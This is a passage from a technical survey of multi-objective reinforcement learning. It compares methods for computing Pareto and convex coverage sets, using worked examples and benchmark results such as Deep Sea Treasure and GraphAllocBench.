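All these methods become harder to use as objectives are added. Exact methods have to handle more corner weights and more complicated hulls, while learning methods have to sample weights from a space that grows rapidly. Park and Sung note that most benchmarks have only two to four objectives and propose compressing longer reward vectors before learning.

One method multiplies the original $K$ rewards by a matrix $A$ to produce a smaller number $m$ of new rewards. The entries of $A$ are positive and each row sums to 1, so each new reward is a weighted average of the original ones. A second network estimates the original rewards from the new ones, and the method adjusts $A$ during training to make this easier.

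Park and Sung prove that any policy in the convex coverage set of the compressed problem is Pareto optimal in the original. A policy that dominated it on the original objectives would also score higher on every compressed objective, because every entry of $A$ is positive. Standard compression methods such as principal component analysis allow negative entries, so they do not guarantee this.

The guarantee does not hold in the other direction. Choosing weights $\mathbf{v}$ for the compressed rewards is equivalent to choosing weights $A^{\top}\mathbf{v}$ for the original ones, and $A^{\top}\mathbf{v}$ is always a weighted average of the rows of $A$. Suppose $A$ reduces three objectives to two and has the rows (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.2, 0.6). The second objective then always has a weight of 0.2, so a policy that is best only when that objective has most of the weight will never appear, although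 it belongs in the original convex coverage set.

Park and Sung tested the method on a simulated moon landing, where they reduced five objectives to three, and on a traffic junction, where they reduced sixteen to four. In both tests, the policies covered a larger hypervolume than those from envelope Q-learning on all the objectives. Each objective at the junction is the waiting time in one incoming lane, and delays in different lanes are often related. The objectives of separate stakeholders may be less related. For those stakeholders, the learned matrix $A$ would rule out some weightings before anyone had discussed them, so a committee would need to see the rows of $A$ as well as the policies.

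## Algorithms that compute the Pareto front

Users who require a deterministic policy and may not judge it by a weighted sum of the objectives need a Pareto coverage set, which can be very large. Suppose an agent makes $n$ choices, numbered from 0 to $n-1$, and earns either $(2^k, 0)$ or $(0, 2^k)$ at choice $k$. With three choices, the rewards are 1, 2 and 4 points, so the first objective can receive any whole number of points from 0 to 7, and the second receives the rest of the 7 points.

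With $n$ choices there are $2^n$ possible value vectors. They all have the same total, $2^n - 1$, so none dominates another and all of them are on the Pareto front. Ten choices give 1,024 vectors. Yet two policies form a convex coverage set: one that always favours the first stakeholder, with scores (1023, 0), and one that always favours the second, with scores (0, 1023). The first has the highest weighted sum if the first stakeholder's weight is at least 1/2, and the second has it otherwise. (At equal weights all 1,024 policies tie, so the convex hull contains every one of them.)

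Two stakeholders who want a nearly even split could pick (512, 511) from the Pareto front. If they had only the convex coverage set, they could get a similar average by tossing a coin, but one would receive everything and the other nothing.

### How large the two sets can be

A process with $|S|$ states and $|A|$ actions has $|A|^{|S|}$ deterministic stationary policies. If the designer allows only these, neither coverage set needs more than $|A|^{|S|}$ policies. No smaller general limit exists for the Pareto front, because the doubling example has $n$ states where the agent chooses between two actions, and its Pareto coverage set contains all $2^n$ policies.

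Convex coverage sets have a much smaller maximum size in processes of this kind, where a choice does not affect later options. With two objectives, the weighted reward of each of a step's two options is linear in the weight $w$, so the better option changes at most once as $w$ rises from 0 to 1. Over $n$ choices, the best policy therefore changes at most $n$ times, and $n + 1$ policies are enough, or 11 for ten choices. With three objectives, the possible weightings form a triangle, and the weightings at which a step's two options tie form at most one line across it. Ten lines divide a triangle into at most 56 regions, so 56 policies are enough for ten choices.

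This limit rises quickly with the number of objectives. If a process had ten choices between two actions, and each of the 20 actions earned its reward on a separate objective, all 1,024 policies would belong to every convex coverage set. The sets can also be larger when early choices affect later options.

Policies that vary over time can make the Pareto front infinite. In White's example, deterministic sequences built from two actions reach every point on a line segment, but two policies are enough to form a convex coverage set.

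If stochastic policies are allowed, the corners and flat pieces of the Pareto front describe it completely. Li and colleagues compared their edge search with a method that first lists every deterministic policy. They used problems with three objectives and at most 8 states and 7 actions, which allow up to 5,764,801 deterministic policies. Their search found every flat piece of the front, while the listing method soon became impractical as they added actions.

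### Approximate fronts

A designer can limit the number of policies by accepting a small error. *Divide and Conquer* (Röpke, Reymond and colleagues, 2025) defines an approximate Pareto front with tolerance $\tau$ as a set of value vectors that contains, for every vector on the true front, a vector within $\tau$ of it on every objective. In the doubling example with ten choices, each stored vector can cover 201 vectors at a tolerance of 100 points, so 6 policies replace 1,024. A tolerance of 10 points requires 49 policies.

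A percentage tolerance works better when scores span a wide range. With 20 choices, a tolerance of 100 points requires 5,217 policies, but a tolerance of 10 per cent requires at most 147. This bound comes from dividing the first stakeholder's scores into bands whose upper end is 1.1 times the lower end, and keeping the policy with the highest second score in each band. Any other policy in the band is less than 10 per cent better than the kept policy on the first score and no better on the second. Covering the scores from 1 to 1,048,575 takes 146 bands, and a score of zero needs one more policy.

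Policies with similar value vectors are guaranteed to have similar utility only if the utility function has no sudden jumps. *Pareto Conditioned Networks* (Reymond, Bargiacchi and Nowé, 2022) cites a bound on the loss. If utility changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance between value vectors, a tolerance of $\tau$ on each of $d$ objectives lowers utility by at most $\tau\sqrt{d}\,L$. For a stakeholder who needs at least 500 points and has no use for 499, no such $L$ exists, and a tolerance of 100 could exclude every policy near her threshold.

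### Pareto Q-learning

In 1982, White also proposed a method for computing the front. It resembles convex hull value iteration but discards only dominated vectors. Discarding them early is safe here too, because a vector that dominates another still does so after the algorithm discounts both, averages them with the same vectors from other states and adds the same reward.

However, the sets grow much faster. In the two-state example from the earlier sections, convex hull value iteration stores at most 3 vectors for $s_0$. If it discarded only dominated vectors, it would store 2 after one round, 6 after two and 24 after three. The extra vectors belong to policies that change their actions over time.

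White's method needs a model of the process, but ordinary Q-learning does not. After each action, Q-learning moves its estimate for that action towards the reward received plus the discounted value of the best next action. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning using Sets of Pareto Dominating Policies* (Van Moffaert and Nowé, 2014) extends this to sets of vectors in an algorithm called Pareto Q-learning.

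The main difficulty is matching old estimates with new ones. If the current action has three stored vectors and the next state has four, the algorithm has to determine which of the four should update which of the three. Labeling the vectors would not help for long, because new vectors appear during learning and old ones become dominated.

Van Moffaert and Nowé avoid the matching by storing two things separately. One is the average immediate reward, $\bar{\mathbf{r}}(s,a)$. The other is the set $ND(s,a)$ of undominated vectors in the next state. The program combines them only when it needs the full set:

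$$\hat{Q}_{set}(s,a) = \{\,\bar{\mathbf{r}}(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbf{q} \;:\; \mathbf{q} \in ND(s,a)\,\}.$$

If an action can lead to several states, the program keeps a reward and a set for each state and weights them by how often that state has followed the action.

While learning, the agent has to choose between actions that each have a set of vectors instead of a single value. Van Moffaert and Nowé tried two ways of ranking actions, by the hypervolume of their sets and by their number of undominated vectors. They also tried choosing at random among actions with at least one undominated vector. The two rankings kept favouring some parts of the front, so the agent stopped updating its estimates elsewhere.

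The algorithm handles only episodic tasks. Van Moffaert and Nowé argue that it should converge because White's procedure and the average rewards both converge, but they do not give a formal proof.

### Following the chosen vector

Once a user has picked a value vector, the agent must choose actions that earn it. If it takes just any undominated action in each state, its total reward can still be dominated. In an example from Van Moffaert and Nowé, the agent first earns (0.2, 0) and then chooses between final rewards of (0.9, 0.5), (2.0, 0.4) and (0, 0.6), none of which dominates another. Suppose the agent could also have ended the task at the start with (1.5, 0.55). Taking (0.9, 0.5) gives a total of (1.1, 0.5), which is worse than (1.5, 0.55) on both objectives, even though both choices looked undominated when the agent made them.

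Van Moffaert and Nowé therefore have the agent track a target return. If the user wants a return of (2.2, 0.4), the agent subtracts the average immediate reward of (0.2, 0) after the first step. This leaves a target of (2.0, 0.4), so the agent takes the action with that value vector. With discounting, it also divides the remainder by $\gamma$.

Random transitions complicate this because the target is an average over the possible next states. Suppose an action leads to state X or state Y with equal probability and no immediate reward. X offers (4, 0) or (1, 2.5), and Y offers only (0, 4). To average (2, 2), the agent must take (4, 0) in X. If it stored only the target (2, 2) and took the closest vector, it would take (1, 2.5) and average (0.5, 3.25). To follow the target exactly, it would have to store the vector planned for each possible next state.

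When no vector matches exactly, Van Moffaert and Nowé choose the one with the smallest sum of absolute differences from the target. In their test on a grid with a 5 per cent chance of a random move, the average return approached the target over repeated runs, but the example with X and Y shows that this method does not always work.

### Chebyshev scalarization

Instead of storing whole sets, a program can search for one policy at a time with Chebyshev scalarization, which can select unsupported policies. The version in the section on sequential decisions includes a small weighted sum. The simplest version keeps only the largest weighted shortfall from the ideal point $\mathbf{z}$:

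$$C(\mathbf{V}) = \max_i\; w_i\,|z_i - V_i|.$$

The best policy is the one with the lowest $C$. For the deterministic stationary policies in the two-state example, with an ideal point of (13, 9) and weights of 0.68 and 0.32, the scores are:

| Value vector | First weighted shortfall | Second weighted shortfall | Larger of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 8.5) | 6.12 | 0.16 | 6.12 |
| (6.5, 8) | 4.42 | 0.32 | 4.42 |
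| (10, 2.5) | 2.04 | 2.08 | 2.08 |
| (12.5, 2) | 0.34 | 2.24 | 2.24 |

The policy that scores (10, 2.5) is best when the first weight is between 0.5 and 0.7, although no weighted sum selects it. The other three policies are best in the remaining ranges: (4, 8.5) up to 0.1, (6.5, 8) from 0.1 to 0.5, and (12.5, 2) from 0.7 up.

The same approach can reach any Pareto optimal vector that is below the ideal point on every objective. If each weight is inversely proportional to the vector's shortfall on that objective, the weighted shortfalls are all equal. A policy with a lower $C$ would then be closer to the ideal point on every objective, so it would dominate the vector, which is impossible for a Pareto optimal vector.

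The weights are harder to interpret than those of a weighted sum, because they do not set a fixed exchange rate between objectives and their effect depends on the ideal point. If the ideal point moves from (13, 9) to (20, 9), the weights of 0.68 and 0.32 select (12.5, 2) instead. A dominated policy can also tie with the one that dominates it, because the score depends only on the largest shortfall. Including the small weighted sum breaks such ties.

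### Why ordinary Q-learning can fail with this score

Q-learning chooses the next action without taking into account the rewards already received in the episode. This works with a weighted sum, but Chebyshev scores do not add up over time, as the earlier example with rewards of (0, 3) and (3, 0) illustrates. The best next action can therefore depend on earlier rewards, because they affect which objective is furthest from the ideal.

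Suppose the agent earns (3, 0) and must then choose between (0, 3) and (1, 1). The possible totals are (3, 3) and (4, 1). With an ideal point of (4, 3) and weights of 0.5 on both objectives, the largest weighted shortfalls of these totals are 0.5 and 1, so the agent should take (0, 3). But if it compares only the future rewards with the ideal point, the largest weighted shortfalls are 2 for (0, 3) and 1.5 for (1, 1), so it takes (1, 1) and ends up with the worse total, (4, 1).

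Van Moffaert, Drugan and Nowé use this score to choose actions in *Scalarized Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*. Their program estimates future returns separately for each objective, then picks the action whose largest shortfall from the ideal point is smallest. During learning, it keeps the ideal point slightly above the best value found so far on each objective. They state that the algorithm converges if the agent tries every action in every state often enough. But a year later, Van Moffaert and Nowé acknowledged that the method has no proof of convergence to the best policy, though they said it can find good solutions in practice.

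One remedy is to include the agent's running total in the state. The agent could then compare (3, 0) + (0, 3) with (3, 0) + (1, 1) and choose correctly. But this enlarges the state space. Before the last of ten choices in the doubling example, the agent would have to distinguish 512 possible totals.

### Searching box by box

Iterated Pareto Referent Optimisation (IPRO), an algorithm by Röpke and colleagues, searches for the Pareto front by solving a series of single-objective problems. It first maximizes each objective separately to get an upper limit on its value, then minimizes each one to get a lower limit. These limits form a box that contains the whole front.

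IPRO repeatedly picks a point $\mathbf{r}$ at a lower corner of the unexplored region. It calls a solver, the "Pareto oracle", to search for a Pareto optimal policy that scores higher than $\mathbf{r}$ on every objective. If the solver returns a policy, IPRO rules out the region below its value vector, where everything is dominated, and the region above it, which no policy can reach. If the solver finds nothing, IPRO rules out the region above $\mathbf{r}$.

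For the four deterministic stationary policies in the two-state example, the first two maximizations give (12.5, 2) and (4, 8.5). The box therefore runs from (4, 2) to (12.5, 8.5), and the search goes as follows:

| Point $\mathbf{r}$ | Policy found above it | Bound on the distance to any undiscovered policy |
|---|---|---|
| none yet | (12.5, 2) and (4, 8.5) | 6.5 |
| (4, 2) | (6.5, 8) | 6 |
| (6.5, 2) | (10, 2.5) | 3.5 |
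| (6.5, 2.5) | none | 0.5 |
| (4, 8) | none | 0.5 |
| (10, 2) | none | 0 |

The search finds (10, 2.5), which optimistic linear support cannot return. A designer who tolerates an error of 0.5 could stop after the third request.

The bound in the last column comes from the upper corners of the unexplored region. Write $U$ for the set of these corners and $F$ for the value vectors found so far. The distance from any undiscovered Pareto optimal vector to the nearest vector in $F$ is at most

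$$\max_{\mathbf{u}\in U}\;\min_{\mathbf{v}\in F}\;\max_i\,|u_i - v_i|.$$

This bound is cautious. After the solver finds (6.5, 8), the bound is 6, although the only missing policy, (10, 2.5), is just 2.5 away from (12.5, 2). Röpke and colleagues prove that the bound never rises and that the algorithm reaches any positive tolerance $\tau$ in finitely many steps. If $k_i$ is the width of the box on objective $i$ divided by $\tau$, rounded up, the number of steps is at most

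$$\prod_i k_i - \prod_i (k_i - 1).$$

For the doubling example with ten choices and a tolerance of 100, both $k_i$ are 11, so the limit is 21 steps. A third objective with the same range would raise the limit to 331, and a fourth to 4,641. Röpke and colleagues note that earlier algorithms for approximate fronts also slow down exponentially as objectives are added.

### What the solver has to do

The solver can maximize the sum of all objectives while requiring each to exceed $\mathbf{r}$ by at least the tolerance. Any solution is Pareto optimal, because a policy that dominated it would also meet the requirements and have a higher sum. Alternatively, the solver can maximize a version of the Chebyshev score that measures how far a policy exceeds $\mathbf{r}$ on its weakest objective.

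With a known, finite model and stochastic policies, standard methods solve the constrained problem in polynomial time, so IPRO can compute an approximate front in polynomial time for a fixed number of objectives. The constrained problem is NP-hard for deterministic policies, with or without memory. IPRO limits how many of these problems a designer must solve but does not make each one easier.

Röpke and colleagues therefore use neural networks as approximate solvers in their experiments and give them the running total of rewards. When transitions are random, using this total still causes an error, because the score should apply to average returns but the network receives only the rewards collected in the current run.

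The guarantees also weaken if the solver makes mistakes. If it misses a policy above $\mathbf{r}$, IPRO closes a region that still contains part of the front. A backtracking procedure corrects the error if IPRO later finds a policy in the closed region. Otherwise, the error goes unnoticed and the reported bound may be too low.

### Networks that take a target return

In Pareto Conditioned Networks, Reymond and colleagues train a single network that takes as input the current state, the return the user wants from now on and the number of steps in which to obtain it. For each action, the network outputs a confidence score that the action will lead to that result.

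The training data come from the agent's own past episodes. Suppose that in the doubling example with three choices, the agent earned (1, 0), (0, 2) and (4, 0), for a total of (5, 2). This episode provides three training examples:

- to get (5, 2) in three steps, favour the first stakeholder;
- to get (4, 2) in the remaining two steps, favour the second;
- to get (4, 0) in the last step, favour the first.

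Supervised learning trains the network to predict the action from the state and the target. This makes training more stable than in Q-learning, where the values the network must match keep changing.

At first the agent acts at random. Later it picks an undominated return from its past episodes, raises one objective by a small random amount and tries to reach the new target. If it succeeds, it adds the better episode to the training data. It stores a limited number of episodes and prefers those close to the current front and far from each other, so that the network does not forget parts of the front. After training, the agent always takes the action with the highest confidence, so its policies are deterministic. They can depend on past rewards, because the agent subtracts each reward from its target.

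Röpke and colleagues describe the method as designed for deterministic processes. Reymond and colleagues allow random transitions in their definitions, but a lucky return in the training data can then make a poor action look good. Suppose one action always earns (5, 5), and another earns (10, 10) with probability 0.1 and nothing otherwise. The best recorded return will soon be (10, 10), which only the second action can produce. A user who asks for (10, 10) therefore gets the second action, which averages (1, 1).

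The network also requires a finite set of actions, and no theorem bounds how much of the front it misses. However, it can learn many policies at once from the same episodes, whereas IPRO searches for one at a time.

### A single policy for the stochastic front

*A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets* (2026) goes back to giving the network weights, but it uses a smooth form of the Chebyshev score. For an ideal point $\mathbf{z}$, weights $\mathbf{w}$ and a smoothing parameter $\tau$, the policy should maximize

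$$u(\mathbf{V}) = -\tau \log \sum_i \exp\!\left(\frac{w_i\,(z_i - V_i)}{\tau}\right).$$

As $\tau$ shrinks, this score approaches the negative of the ordinary Chebyshev score. Because every objective still affects the score slightly, a dominated policy never ties with the policy that dominates it.

The method aims to cover the Pareto coverage set of stochastic stationary policies, so it does not look for unsupported deterministic ones. In the two-state example, with the ideal point and weights used above, the ordinary Chebyshev score would now select (10.6, 3.9) instead of (10, 2.5). This point is on the long edge between (6.5, 8) and (12.5, 2). The smooth score with $\tau = 0.5$ selects about (10.98, 3.52), also exactly on that edge. CAPQL's bonus for random choice moves solutions slightly off the front.

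The paper proves that each set of positive weights selects exactly one value vector, that this vector is Pareto optimal, and that every vector on the front has weights that select it. It also proves that small changes in the weights cause only small changes in the selected vector, as long as no weight gets too close to zero. A weighted sum lacks this property, as the jump at equal weights in the two-state example showed.

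Chebyshev scores do not add up, so the algorithm replaces the score with a new weighted sum in each round. The weights are the rates at which the score would improve if each objective rose slightly from its current average. At (12.5, 2), for example, they are about 0.05 and 0.95 after rescaling, so the algorithm concentrates on the second objective in the next round. Because the weighted rewards add up, the algorithm can improve the policy with a standard single-objective method. A penalty for large changes keeps each new policy close to the last, and the remaining error in the score falls at least in proportion to one over the number of rounds.

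These proofs apply to finite processes with a known model. The paper offers no theory for the neural-network version, which must also estimate the ideal point from data. The version for continuous actions, such as the forces in a robot's joints, uses only part of the method because the full update is difficult to run stably.

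## Benchmark experiments: what weighted sums find and miss

Most of the guarantees above assume an exact solver, and few cover neural networks, so researchers also test learning algorithms on benchmark tasks. The most informative tasks have a Pareto front small enough to list in full, so researchers can see which policies an algorithm has missed.

### Ten treasures on the sea floor

Deep Sea Treasure, which Vamplew and co-authors published in 2011, is the best known of these tasks. A submarine starts in the top left corner of a grid and moves one square at a time. Each step costs one point of time, and the dive ends when the submarine reaches one of ten treasures. Treasures further away are worth more. *Latent-Conditioned Policy Gradient for Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives the values for two common versions and notes that the front consists of the shortest routes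 to the treasures. Without discounting, the front is:

| Steps | Treasure, original version | Best at some weighting? | Treasure, convex version | Best at some weighting? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | yes | 0.7 | yes |
| 3 | 2 | no | 8.2 | yes |
| 5 | 3 | no | 11.5 | yes |
| 7 | 5 | no | 14.0 | yes |
| 8 | 8 | no | 15.1 | yes |
| 9 | 16 | no | 16.1 | yes |
| 13 | 24 | no | 19.6 | yes |
| 14 | 50 | no | 20.3 | only in a tie |
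| 17 | 74 | no | 22.4 | yes |
| 19 | 124 | yes | 23.7 | yes |

In the original version, going from the nearest treasure to the furthest gains 123 points for 18 extra steps, or about 6.8 points a step. The furthest treasure has the highest weighted sum if the penalty per step is less than that, and the nearest does if it is more. The two tie when the weight on treasure is 6/47, or about 0.13. Even then, with a penalty of 6.8 points per step, every other treasure is more than 12 points behind. So the convex coverage set contains two of the ten policies, as *Dynamic Weights in Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) also reports. That paper's experiments use a redesigned map in which each treasure is best for about a tenth of the weightings.

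In the convex version, each of the first extra steps adds 3.75 points and each of the last adds 0.65. All ten policies are on the convex hull, but nine are enough for a convex coverage set, because the policy that reaches the treasure worth 20.3 is optimal only when its neighbours are equally good.

A result on "Deep Sea Treasure" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which version was used. According to its *Deep Sea Treasure* page, MO-Gymnasium, a standard software library of test tasks, uses the convex map by default. A paper's description of the front can also be misleading. *Split the Differences, Pool the Rest* (2026) describes treasures that grow exponentially with distance and calls the front "strictly convex", although such growth creates the dent that weighted sums miss.

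The task is also very easy. It is deterministic, and an ordinary Q-learner needs a table of only about 240 entries. Cassimon, Eyckerman and colleagues (2021), in *A Review of the Deep Sea Treasure problem*, count 60 squares that the submarine can reach and four actions. They consider the task unrepresentative of practical problems and propose a harder version with fuel as a third objective.

### Three reasons for a missing policy

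A program may miss a policy because no weighting selects it, as with the eight middle treasures. It may also miss one because learning failed and the program returned a policy worse than the best one for its weights. Or the designer may have excluded the policy, for instance by allowing only deterministic policies, which rules out the even split (7.25, 7.25) in the two-state example.

If the front is known, the linear program for E-admissibility shows whether any weighting selects the missing policy. Learning failed if the learning algorithm missed a policy that is uniquely optimal at a weighting it trained on. The last cause applies if no permitted policy has the missing value vector. In Deep Sea Treasure, a deterministic stationary policy can follow a fixed route to each of the ten treasures, so even this narrow class excludes none of them.

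Whether weighted sums miss anything useful, however, depends on whether random choice is allowed. A submarine that heads for the nearest or the furthest treasure with equal probability averages 62.5 points and 10 steps, which is better than 50 points in 14 steps. Similar lotteries dominate each of the other seven middle treasures, so people who accept lotteries and judge by averages do not need any of the eight middle treasures.

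In *An empirical investigation of value-based multi-objective reinforcement learning for stochastic environments*, Ding, Vamplew and colleagues (2025) separate two of the ways learning can go wrong when outcomes are random: Q-learning decides one state at a time, and its value estimates are noisy. Deep Sea Treasure has no random outcomes, so experiments on it cannot reveal problems that only randomness causes.

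### Two, three and nine solutions

Shah and Jeewa (2025), in *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL*, ran three kinds of Q-learning on the original treasure values with a discount factor of 0.9. Two versions turned the estimates into a single score, one with a weighted sum and one with Chebyshev scalarization, and trained separately for 11 weightings in steps of 0.1. The third was Pareto Q-learning, which learns a whole set of policies at once. The results are averages over ten runs with different random seeds:

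| | Weighted sum | Chebyshev | Pareto Q-learning | Reported true front |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solutions at the end | 2 | 3 | 9 | 10 |
| Steps until results levelled off | 150,000 | 150,000 | 60,000 | – |
| Hypervolume | 777.66 | 779.28 | 801.82 | 801.84 |

The methods probably differ more in training steps than the table suggests. The set-up implies that the step counts for the first two methods are per weighting. If so, the total is about 1.65 million steps.

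Pareto Q-learning found all nine policies on the discounted front. The solution it was counted as missing, (6.78, −7.46), reaches the treasure worth 24 after 13 steps. That solution is not on the front because, with this much discounting, the treasure worth 16 after 9 steps scores (6.89, −6.13), which is better on both objectives.

The weighted-sum learner also found both treasures that a weighted sum can select, the nearest and the furthest. Discounting moves the switch between them to a weight of about 0.30, so four of the 11 weightings select the nearest and seven the furthest. Even with discounting, no weighting selects any of the other treasures, so neither longer training nor a finer grid of weights would have found them.

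The Chebyshev learner did fall short. Suppose the ideal point is 4 above the best discounted return on each objective, in line with Shah and Jeewa's setting. An exact solver would then return five treasures at these 11 weightings, worth 1, 5, 16, 50 and 124. The other four policies on the front would need weights that Shah and Jeewa did not try. But the learner ended with only three solutions, usually the two end treasures and the one worth 3, which is not among the five. The likely cause, described in the previous section, is that this kind of Q-learning ignores rewards already received. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Based on Decomposition* (2023) pairs the Chebyshev score with a learner that takes past rewards into account, and reports that it can reach policies in the dent. It also notes that the ideal point is often hard to set in advance.

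Shah and Jeewa add that both scalarized learners found solutions during training and later lost them, though they do not say how many. They treat this as a weakness, but for the weighted-sum learner it is partly a result of successful training. A submarine that first learns to fetch the treasure worth 50 and later switches to the one worth 124 has improved its weighted sum. A designer who wants to keep the earlier policy can save a copy.

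Their second task, Four-Room, has three objectives and asks an agent to collect coloured shapes. The weighted sum did better, with a hypervolume of 71.38 against 49 for the Chebyshev score. Each method was run with 64 weightings. The results table gives 12 solutions for the weighted sum and 9 for Chebyshev, but the text gives 14 and 11. The Chebyshev learner found nothing new after 400,000 steps, while the weighted-sum learner was still finding solutions after 600,000. Pareto Q-learning could not handle the number of state-action combinations. Nobody knows the full Pareto front of this task, so the experiment cannot show whether a missing policy was unsupported, needed other weights or was not learned.

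### How the measure decides the winner

On Deep Sea Treasure, the weighted-sum learner found two solutions out of nine and still got 97 per cent of the maximum hypervolume. Hypervolume is the size of the region that the policies dominate, measured from a reference point, and Shah and Jeewa placed theirs at zero treasure and 50 time steps. From so far away, the two end treasures already cover almost the whole region. For the undiscounted front, other reference points give very different results:

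| Reference point | Two end treasures | All ten treasures | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, −50) | 3,862 | 4,255 | 91% |
| (0, −25) | 762 | 1,155 | 66% |
| (1, −19) | 0 | 393 | 0% |

The eight middle treasures add 393 in every row, but the amount they are compared with changes. The last reference point, the "nadir", combines the lowest score on each objective anywhere on the front, and a perfect convex coverage set measured from it scores zero. Röpke and colleagues use the nadir in their experiments, but warn that the choice of reference point can distort results.

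The other common measure averages the best weighted sum over many weightings. The two end treasures alone achieve the maximum score, since no other treasure ever raises the best sum. The smaller two-state example shows the same difference between the measures. Its three supported policies, (4, 8.5), (6.5, 8) and (12.5, 2), have a hypervolume of 66 from the reference point (0, 0). Adding the unsupported policy (10, 2.5) raises this to 67.75. The average best weighted sum, with all weights equally likely, is about 8.79 with or without it.

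Weighted sums alone cannot show that a method misses unsupported policies, and hypervolume alone can make the omission look negligible or complete. The average weighted sum is the right measure if users will apply weights. Otherwise, the most direct check is to compare the results with a known front, policy by policy.

### IPRO against methods built for weighted sums

Röpke and colleagues make a comparison of this kind for IPRO, the algorithm that searches for the front box by box. They ran it with three standard learning algorithms as its solver (PPO, A2C and DQN). The baselines were Pareto Conditioned Networks and two methods built for weighted sums, GPI-LS and envelope Q-learning. Their error measure is the distance from the found set to the worst-covered policy on the front, counting only the objective with the largest gap. The averages over five runs were:

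| Method | Deep Sea Treasure | Minecart | MO-Reacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPRO with PPO | 0.0 | 0.66 | 5.75 |
| IPRO with A2C | 0.2 | 0.54 | 2.84 |
| IPRO with DQN | 0.0 | 1.11 | 15.02 |
| Pareto Conditioned Networks | 0.0 | 0.67 | 18.95 |
| GPI-LS | 5.2 | 0.42 | 8.50 |
| Envelope Q-learning | 28.6 | 0.42 | 11.41 |

On Deep Sea Treasure, IPRO and Pareto Conditioned Networks recovered the complete front in most runs, although IPRO tended to need more experience. In an earlier test by Reymond and colleagues, Pareto Conditioned Networks also found all ten treasures, while one of the two baselines found only the ends of the front.

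The errors of the two weighted-sum methods seem odd at first. A set with only the two end treasures would have an error of 50, because the treasure worth 74 is 50 points from the one worth 124. GPI-LS averaged 5.2, so it must have recorded several treasures that no weighting selects. This is probably because Röpke and colleagues saved every undominated result that each method produced during training, including the middle treasures that GPI-LS would have found before it settled on the ends. Shah and Jeewa counted only what their learners could do at the time of each test.

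Envelope Q-learning, by contrast, must have missed an end treasure in at least one of its five runs. Its error of 28.6 has a spread of 46.77 across those runs, which is possible only if at least one run had an error above 50, and a run with an error that large must have missed an end treasure. Each end treasure is selected by some weighting, so the miss was a failure of learning rather than a limit of weighted sums.

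Minecart, where a cart mines two ores and tries to save fuel, has random outcomes and a front that its designers made convex. As expected, the weighted-sum methods had the lowest errors there. But IPRO, with PPO or A2C as the solver, had the smallest maximum utility loss over a sample of randomly generated utility functions. These functions are increasing and nonlinear, and tend towards risk aversion. The ranking of methods on a single task therefore depends on which utility functions the researcher assumes users have.

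In MO-Reacher, a robot arm must stay close to four balls, with one objective per ball, and the front is mostly convex. IPRO had the lowest error of any method when it used A2C and the second highest when it used DQN, so the quality of the solver mattered more than the choice between the two kinds of method. Röpke and colleagues estimated the true fronts by pooling the final results of all methods, so a policy that every method missed would not count as an error.

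### CAPQL on simulated robots

Lu and colleagues tested CAPQL, the method that adds a bonus for random choice, on four simulated robots (Hopper, Walker2D, HalfCheetah and Humanoid). They trained each method five times, for about a million steps each time, and regularly measured its average weighted return over ten random weightings. CAPQL learned faster than its rivals and scored consistently higher on all four robots. Its results also varied far less between runs than those of a version of envelope Q-learning that Lu and colleagues adapted to continuous actions. They present these results as curves, without a table of final scores.

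The original envelope Q-learning needs a finite list of actions, so Lu and colleagues allowed it five settings per joint, or 125 actions for Hopper's three joints. A low score could mean that the best movements were not on the list. The adapted version has no such restriction, which makes the comparison fairer. Its shortfall cannot be due to missing actions.

The gain probably comes from steadier learning. CAPQL can also reach stochastic policies on the flat edges of the front, but these never have a higher weighted sum than the best corner, so they don't raise its score on this test. A further experiment on Hopper fits this explanation. As Lu and colleagues strengthened the bonus from 0.02, training became faster and more stable, but at 0.8 final performance dropped.

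Lu and colleagues also tested only weightings within 22.5 degrees of equal weights, which for two objectives would mean weights between about 0.29 and 0.71. On the original Deep Sea Treasure, the route to the treasure worth 124 is optimal for every weighting in that range, so a program that had learned only that route would get a perfect score.

### Fronts with gaps: GraphAllocBench

Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GraphAllocBench*, built a set of 19 problems in which a program allocates a city's resources among competing demands. They designed some of the objectives to give the front dents and gaps. Each program is a single network that receives the weights as an input. For 16 of the problems, they could list every possible allocation and so compute the highest possible hypervolume. These are the average shares of it that four methods reached over five runs on three of the problems:

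| Problem | PD-MORL | Envelope Q-learning | PSL | PCPL-PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0: smooth, convex front | 0.973 | 0.889 | 0.990 | 1.000 |
| 1c: two objectives, dents and gaps | 0.136 | 0.065 | 0.211 | 0.282 |
| 3b: five objectives, dents and gaps | 0.013 | 0.112 | 0.197 | 0.295 |

PSL had the highest hypervolume on 10 of the 16 problems. Jiang and colleagues' own method, PCPL-PPO, led on the hardest problems, but its result on problem 1c varied by 0.213 around an average of 0.282. Jiang and colleagues advise readers to treat such rankings as trends.

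Weighted sums cannot fully explain the low scores. Jiang and colleagues trained PCPL-PPO with a smooth Chebyshev score, which can select policies in nonconvex parts of the Pareto front. On problem 1c, where one objective stays at zero until production passes a threshold, they observed that the program often produced too little to pass it. This wasted resources and left many allocations at zero on that objective, although at most one such allocation can be Pareto optimal.

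A second measure in the benchmark, the share of a program's results that none of its other results dominates, helps to detect such failures. An exact solver with positive weights would always score 1, so a lower score points to a failure of learning. PCPL-PPO scored 0.54 on problem 1c. PSL scored 0.09 on problem 3b, so about nine in ten of its allocations were worse than another it produced. This matters to a user who enters one set of weights and receives one allocation, even where hypervolume is high. On problem 5c, PSL had slightly more hypervolume than PCPL-PPO (0.924 against 0.898), but only 27 per cent of its results were undominated, against 86 per cent for PCPL-PPO.

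The third measure, the ordering score, shows whether an objective's result rises with its weight. On the largest problems, with 100 demands, it moved in the opposite direction to hypervolume. A network designed for graphs raised the hypervolume on problem 6a from 3.6 million to 14.2 million, while the ordering score fell from 0.86 to 0.67.

Neither of the two added measures shows whether a program has missed unsupported policies. On the original Deep Sea Treasure, a program that found only the two end treasures would score 1 on both. Envelope Q-learning's 0.065 on problem 1c could therefore reflect either the limits of weighted sums or poor learning. Because the allocations can be listed, a researcher could tell which by computing the hypervolume of the supported ones alone and comparing it with the program's.

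## Studies on patient and epidemic data

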